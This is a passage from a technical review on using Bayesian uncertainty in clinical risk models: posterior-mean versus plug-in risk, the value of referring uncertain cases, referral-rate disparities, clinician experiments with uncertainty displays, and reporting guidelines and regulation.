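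A hospital can check a posterior mean risk directly against outcomes, which it cannot do with the width of an interval. It can collect 1,000 patients whose logit distributions have a centre near −2.4 and a standard deviation near 1.2. The plug-in risk predicts 83 events among them, and the posterior mean predicts 127. Chance variation is only about 10 events, so the observed count can distinguish the two. If the count is near 83, the distributions are too wide or wrongly centred, and averaging over them leads to needless treatment.

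### How much the posterior mean gains

The best measurements of the gain come from conventional risk models. Sadatsafavi and Riley, in *Progression to the mean*, used the records of GUSTO-I, a trial of emergency treatments for heart attack in which 2,851 of 40,830 patients died within 30 days. They drew 250, 500 or 1,000 patients at random, fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors, and measured its net benefit on the patients left out. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size. The smallest samples contained about 17 deaths each.

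They compared four priors: a flat prior, which does not pull the coefficients; the Jeffreys prior, which needs no tuning and pulls risks mildly towards 50%; a log-F(2,2) prior; and a Gaussian prior whose width is determined by the data. For each prior they computed both the plug-in risk and the posterior mean, using a Laplace approximation. They reported standardised net benefit, which is the improvement in net benefit over the better default strategy, divided by the event rate. The table shows the results for a 2% threshold.

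| Prior | Plug-in, 250 patients | Posterior mean, 250 patients | Equivalent sample, from 250 | From 500 | From 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −0.019 | 0.022 | 520 | 836 | 1,392 |
| Jeffreys | 0.014 | 0.021 | 327 | 563 | 1,132 |
| Log-F(2,2) | 0.007 | 0.024 | 401 | 627 | 1,120 |
| Gaussian, width from data | 0.009 | 0.014 | 295 | 559 | 1,078 |

The last three columns give the number of patients the plug-in risk would need to match the net benefit of the posterior mean, read from a curve of net benefit against sample size. Under the Jeffreys prior, a model fitted to 250 patients and averaged over its posterior had the same net benefit as a plug-in model fitted to about 327. The relative gain shrinks as samples grow, from 31% more patients at 250 to 13% at 1,000, because the posterior narrows and the two risk estimates converge. The posterior mean also had the higher net benefit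 at thresholds of 5% and 10%. The difference was within simulation noise in only one of the 36 comparisons.

The gains from averaging are modest in absolute terms. With 250 patients and a 7% event rate, averaging adds about one true positive per 2,000 patients under the Jeffreys prior and about three per 1,000 under the flat prior, where the plug-in model was worse than treating everyone. Averaging takes a hospital almost no effort, though, and MacKay's formula performed nearly as well as precise numerical integration. With 250 patients, replacing the flat prior with the Jeffreys prior improved the plug-in model about four times as much as then adding averaging did. After averaging, three of the four priors gave almost the same result.

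Sadatsafavi and Riley fitted their models to 500 patients, 27 of whom died. For Sam, a 61-year-old who has had a first heart attack, the plug-in risk is 3.2% and the posterior mean 3.6% under the flat prior. These rise to 3.6% and 4.0% under the Jeffreys prior, and to 4.4% and 4.8% under the Gaussian prior. At a treatment threshold of 4%, the choice of prior affects Sam's treatment at least as much as the choice between the plug-in risk and the posterior mean.

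A second set of simulations used invented patients whose true risks were known, with thresholds at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those risks. The posterior mean was better at the lowest threshold and mostly better at the middle one, but slightly worse at the highest. With 2.5 events per predictor and a flat prior, standardised net benefit at the highest threshold fell from 0.095 to 0.082. This does not contradict the proof, which assumes that the prior is right. A likely cause is that averaging pulled most risks up towards 50%, so the models overestimated risk by about 5% overall. Van Calster and Vickers found that overestimation is harmful at high thresholds.

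All of these models are regressions, and their posteriors were well calibrated. In the simulated data, the 95% intervals contained the risk that the model would have given with unlimited data between 92% and 96% of the time, depending on the prior. Sadatsafavi and Riley suggest that the same format, a set of estimates with a covariance matrix, could in principle be used for neural networks, but they did not test any. A network has far more weights than a seven-variable regression, so its posterior may still be wide at sample sizes where the regression posteriors had narrowed, and averaging could then help more. Its approximate posterior is also more likely to be wrong, and averaging over a wrong posterior can give an estimate further from the true risk than the plug-in estimate.

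## Referring uncertain cases and showing uncertainty to clinicians

When a doctor must decide now whether to treat, the best rule is to treat if the posterior mean risk reaches the threshold. Often the doctor can instead order another test, ask a senior colleague or wait a day. The spread of the risk distribution then matters too, because it affects how much the doctor could gain by learning more.

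### What it is worth to know the true risk

If someone could tell the doctor a patient's true risk $p$, the doctor would treat only when $p$ is above the threshold $z$. The average gain over the best decision available now is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\max\!\Big(0,\frac{p-z}{1-z}\Big)\right] - \max\!\Big(0,\frac{\mathbb{E}[p]-z}{1-z}\Big).$$

The table gives $V$ at a 10% threshold for the four hypothetical patients, all with a central risk of 8.3%. The unit is true positives per 1,000 patients of that kind.

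| Patient | Standard deviation of the logit | 95% interval | Best action now | Value of knowing the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5.8% to 11.8% | Do not treat | about 2 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.9% to 49% | Treat | about 33 |
| C, exact posterior | 0.45 | 3.6% to 18% | Do not treat | about 12 |
| D, exact posterior | 1.95 | 0.2% to 81% | Treat | about 40 |
| C or D, mean-field | 0.62 | 2.6% to 23% | Do not treat | about 21 |

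There is a 57% chance that learning patient B's true risk would reverse the decision to treat. For patient A, the chance that learning the true risk would change the decision is only about one in six, and in those cases the risk would be only slightly above the threshold.

A review is worthwhile if its burden is less than $V$. At a 10% threshold, the harm of 1,000 needless treatments offsets the benefit of 111 true positives. If a review is a tenth as bad as a needless treatment, the burden of 1,000 reviews offsets the benefit of 11 true positives, so review is well worthwhile for patients like B but not for patients like A.

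No real review reveals the true risk, so $V$ is an upper limit on the gain from resolving model uncertainty. A review that resolved half the variance of B's logit would have a value of about 19 per 1,000.

A new test can be worth more than $V$, because it adds a variable and so reduces data uncertainty as well. Suppose a patient's risk is known to be exactly 8.4%, so that $V$ is zero. A blood test is positive in 20% of such patients, and the risk is 30% after a positive result and 3% after a negative one. Treating only those who test positive gains 44 true positives per 1,000 patients, so a test can be worth ordering even when model uncertainty is low.

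*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes a prototype, SepsisLab, that uses uncertainty to suggest the next laboratory test for patients who may have sepsis. The software repeatedly fills in missing results with plausible values and measures how much the predicted risk varies. It then estimates which single result would reduce that variation most. In a test on MIMIC-III, the network's AUROC was 0.79 with every laboratory result hidden, 0.89 after requesting the 9.6% of values selected by the software, and 0.90 with all of them.

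SepsisLab selects the test predicted to reduce uncertainty most, which isn't always the most useful one. If treatment starts at a 10% risk, a result that could only move a patient's risk between 40% and 80% would greatly reduce uncertainty without changing the treatment. Six clinicians tried the prototype and liked it, but the evaluation did not measure their diagnostic performance.

The same calculation works for a whole model. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, define the expected value of perfect information as the average net benefit lost because the model is not the correct one for its variables. With 1,000 patients from the GUSTO-I heart attack trial and a 2% threshold, net benefit was 0.0006 higher with their model than with the better default strategy, and would have been 0.0011 higher with the correct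 model. The difference between the two gains is one true positive per 2,000 patients. This average helps a research team decide whether to collect more records, but it doesn't show which patients need a review.

### Referral rules and staff capacity

Riley and colleagues suggest looking at how much of a patient's risk distribution lies on each side of the threshold. They say the doctor might seek more information if 60% is below and 40% above. This measure is easy to explain, but it leaves out how far the risk could be from the threshold. For a patient whose central risk is exactly 10% and whose 95% interval runs from 9.2% to 10.9%, the split is 50 to 50, which is more even than patient B's. Yet knowing this patient's true risk is worth only about 2 per 1,000, because a wrong decision at 9.2% or 10.9% does almost no harm.

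A second kind of rule is to refer every patient whose interval contains the threshold. Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*, applied it to 8,439 patients with cancer, of whom 15.5% needed emergency or hospital care within 30 days of starting chemotherapy. They used Bayesian logistic regressions with 760 variables and set the threshold at 16%, about the event rate. With intervals of one standard deviation either side of the mean, the best model's predictions were too uncertain to classify 28% of patients automatically. With 95% intervals, the share was 46%. Across all the thresholds and intervals they tried, it ranged from 7% to 72%.

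Such a rule doesn't account for how many patients staff can review. A clinic that can review 5% of its patients can't follow a rule that refers 46%, and narrowing the interval until it refers only 5% may not select the patients who would benefit most from review. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 50 are like B and 950 are like A. All of their 95% intervals contain 10%, so the rule refers everyone. If the clinic has time to review 50 and picks them at random, perfect reviews gain about 0.17 true positives. If it ranks patients by $V$ and reviews the 50 like B, perfect reviews gain about 1.7.

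Ranking by entropy, as in MedCertAIn's selective prediction, has a different fault. It sends patients with a predicted risk near 50% for review first, but if the treatment threshold is 10%, many of them need treatment whatever the reviewer finds.

Any ranking depends on the uncertainty estimates behind it. Under the mean-field approximation, patients C and D have the same $V$ of 21, so a clinic with time to review only one of them would have no basis for choosing. Under the exact posterior, D's $V$ is more than three times C's. The actual loss from not reviewing D is larger still, because the approximation also puts D's posterior mean below the threshold, so D goes untreated without a review. A perfect review would gain about 128 true positives per 1,000 such patients.

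Fanconi and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they fitted one model with mean-field variational inference and others with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes to the coefficients and accepts or rejects each one. The mean-field model overestimated risk and left many more patients unclassified. For the three patients whose distributions they plotted, it put most of the probability near 0% and 100%, while sampling under the same prior gave much narrower distributions. The mean-field model's log loss was 0.539, worse than the roughly 0.43 from giving every patient the 15.5% event rate. This fits the finding of Odgers and colleagues that the mean-field approximation can be far too uncertain about ordinary patients when there are many variables. However, Fanconi and colleagues used a basic sampler in 760 dimensions, which may have explored too few of the possible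 coefficient values.

Among the patients each model kept rather than referred, the mean-field model nevertheless had the highest sensitivity and the highest score on a measure combining sensitivity with precision. It kept fewer patients than the other models, and overestimating risk catches more events. A hospital that judged the models only on the patients they kept could have chosen the worst one.

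### Unequal referral rates

In the chemotherapy study, the median standard deviation of the risk was 6.5 percentage points for Black patients and 3.9 for White patients. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the small number of Black patients, 233 in the whole cohort, may explain the gap. Part of it probably comes from the sigmoid, which is steeper at risks closer to 50%. About 22% of the Black patients had the event, compared with 14% of the White patients. If the logits of the two groups were equally uncertain and typical risks matched these rates, the standard deviation of the risk would be about 1.4 times as large for Black patients, compared with the observed 1.7 times. The same effect probably explains why patients with prostate cancer, only 2% of whom had the event, had the least uncertain risks of any cancer type.

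An interval rule generally refers patients with wider distributions more often. It would also refer older patients more often, since uncertainty rose with age in Dusenberry and colleagues' network. Whether this is unfair depends on what follows a referral. A phone call from an experienced nurse is a benefit that Black patients would receive more often, but a week's delay is a harm. Equalizing referral rates would mean automating decisions about the people whose estimates are weakest. Riley and colleagues point out that a model that reports a single figure has the same weakness but does not show it. More records from a group would narrow the part of its referral gap that comes from small numbers, but not the part that comes from higher risk.

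### Experiments with clinicians

A referral rule can use a model's uncertainty without the clinician seeing it. Experiments on showing clinicians the uncertainty are small and mostly concern images.

The most informative study is a randomised trial by Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled prescriptions with reference images, 100 times with help from a neural network and 100 times without. Half of them saw only the network's verdict, shown as checkboxes. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions from Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers deliberately included many of the network's mistakes, so its advice was right only 79% of the time.

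| Situation | Cases per pharmacist | Correct without help | Correct with verdict only | Correct with verdict and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, network rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, network accepts it | 2 | – | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, network accepts it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, network rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Overall, pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time without help, 94.2% with the verdict alone and 93.1% with both the verdict and the histogram. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong pill. That conclusion rests on the second row, which covers two cases for each of 15 pharmacists. They made 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the histogram and 23 without it.

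The histogram's clearer effect was to make pharmacists more cautious. By the figures in the table, they accepted about one fewer wrong pill and rejected about two more right pills per 100 cases. That is worthwhile if a dispensing error is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary check, as it surely is. But a quarter of the pills in the experiment were wrong, whereas Lester and colleagues cite an error rate of 1.5% in practice. If pharmacists behaved the same way at that rate, they would make more than 40 extra unnecessary checks for each extra error they caught.

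The histogram group was also faster than the verdict-only group in all four situations, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds, but its pharmacists were about seven years younger, which could explain some of the difference.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, on breast ultrasound images. After a first round without help, the clinicians saw a diagnosis from software that was 81% accurate, and later rounds added its probabilities and the suspected location of the tumour. High confidence scores raised trust so much that clinicians relied too heavily on the software and became less accurate. Low scores reduced trust and agreement with the software and slowed diagnosis. Every clinician went through the rounds in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have affected comparisons between rounds.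 The scores were class probabilities, which don't separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty.

Two smaller studies measured different outcomes. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that a network had drawn on spinal scans. Seeing the network's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut review time from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the outlines are accurate enough to justify the trust. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five experts blood-cell images with a network's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the prediction in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The study deliberately included some wrong predictions with low uncertainty, so part of the error came from the score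 itself. Everyone saw the scores, so the study can't show whether the experts would have done better without them.

A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies on showing users how certain an AI system is. In one, this information improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the system showed high certainty. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the system was uncertain.

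These experiments mostly asked clinicians to judge whether a classification was right. Interpreting a patient's risk distribution is a different task, because no one can check the risk by examining an image more closely. Still, the results suggest that people respond strongly to displayed confidence, which is a reason to worry about networks whose intervals are too narrow.

### Intervals, distributions and numbers of similar patients

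An interval is the most familiar way to show uncertainty. SepsisLab draws one as a shaded band around a line of predicted risk over time. Its designers chose the band because earlier work found that people place high trust in confidence intervals, though they acknowledge that other displays lead to more accurate judgements of risk.

A full distribution gives clinicians more information than a single risk estimate. In *Predicting the amputation risk for patients with diabetic foot ulceration*, Hüsers, Hafer and colleagues (2020) fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to data from 237 patients, 75 of whom had an amputation within six months. They used a published study to set the prior on each risk factor. Their tool displays the whole posterior as a curve, with the median and 95% interval marked. The median risk is 4.4% for a moderate ulcer (95% interval 0.2% to 13%) and 63% for a severe one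 (37.2% to 85.9%).

Hüsers and colleagues read the moderate ulcer's narrower interval as a sign that the model is more confident about it, and a doctor shown these curves could easily make the same inference. On the logit scale, however, the moderate ulcer's interval is wider, at about 4.3 units compared with 2.3 for the severe ulcer. The curves also mark the median, while a treatment decision needs the mean. For the moderate ulcer, the mean is probably higher than the median of 4.4% because the distribution has a long upper tail. Hüsers and colleagues say that clinicians would need training to use the intervals, and they didn't test the display on any clinicians.

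A newer format replaces the interval with a count. Steyerberg (2026) calls it the "number of patients like you", or effective sample size: the number of patients with the same profile that would give an equally precise estimate. *Effective Sample Size Quantifies Uncertainty in Individual Risk*, a summary of a 2025 paper by Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, describes a version for machine-learning models and notes that it can take a lot of computation. For a logit with variance $s^2$ and a risk of $p$, the earlier formula for identical patients gives

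$$n = \frac{1}{s^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

Patient A's 8.3% estimate is as well supported as if it came from data on about 330 patients exactly like A. For patient B the equivalent number is about 9, and a group that small would have fewer than one event on average. Many doctors would probably find "9 patients" easier to act on than "0.9% to 49%".

Any error in the variance also distorts the effective sample size. Patient D's is about 3 under the exact posterior and 34 under the mean-field approximation. The prior also adds to the count. If a Gaussian process prior has a centre of 7% and a spread of 1, a patient unlike anyone in the records has an effective sample size of 15. All 15 come from the prior, so describing them as "patients like you" would be false.

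Riley and colleagues describe another interval that a hospital can check against outcomes. It comes from the calibration curve, which shows the observed event rate at each level of predicted risk in a new set of patients. In one example, a model predicted a 20% risk of breast cancer recurrence for some women, and the interval for that group's actual risk ran from about 25% to 45%. Unlike a posterior over weights, such an interval can reveal miscalibration. But it depends only on the predicted risk, so patients A and B would get the same interval if a model reported plug-in risks.

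### Whether to show intervals for individuals

Riley and colleagues recommend quantifying and presenting the uncertainty of a risk model's predictions, even when doctors act on a single figure. An interval shows how strong the evidence behind the figure is, and reviewers who see wide intervals can reject a model built on too little data. Patients may also want to know how reliable a prediction is. One member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled wondering this about a consultant's "70% chance of survival" and said an interval might have changed the treatment.

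For the opposing side, they cite Kattan and a textbook by Gerds and Kattan, who object that a single risk already expresses uncertainty. A doctor who tells a patient that 30 in 100 similar people will die within five years is also saying that nobody knows which 30. An interval around the 30 adds a second kind of doubt, which many patients would find hard to separate from the first. Decision theory supports this side when there are only two options, because the width of the interval should then not affect the treatment. A doctor who saw the interval might let it change the treatment and do worse on average.

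Riley and colleagues accept much of this. They don't recommend showing uncertainty to every patient, and they cite international guidance on decision aids that warns it can be distressing and hard to understand. To illustrate when it helps, they describe a man with an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. He might reasonably decline a biopsy if he were 85 with several other illnesses, but ask for more information if he were 40 and healthy. The younger man has this third option, so the example agrees with the calculation of $V$, which shows that the interval is useful when someone can act on it.

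Another objection is that the interval may seem to cover all the uncertainty. A doctor who sees "5.8% to 11.8%" for patient A will probably take it as the range of A's true risk, but the interval leaves out the effects of model type, measurements and hospital that Barreñada and colleagues measured.

### Reporting guidelines and regulation

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for clinical prediction models, papers should report confidence intervals for performance measures such as AUROC, including in key subgroups. Those intervals describe a model's average behaviour and would be the same for patients A and B. Riley and colleagues would also have developers publish what others need to compute an interval for an individual patient, such as the covariance matrix of the coefficients or the full set of models fitted to resampled data. A full covariance matrix is impractical for a network with millions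 of weights, so developers would have to publish an approximation and say which one they used.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy, and requires that the people overseeing the system be able to stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it. Neither provision mentions an interval for each patient. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, with its Canadian and British counterparts, published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under one of them, developers should focus on how well the clinician and the software perform together. A developer who adds an uncertainty display could meet that principle with a trial like the pharmacists', using real risk estimates and a realistic event rate.
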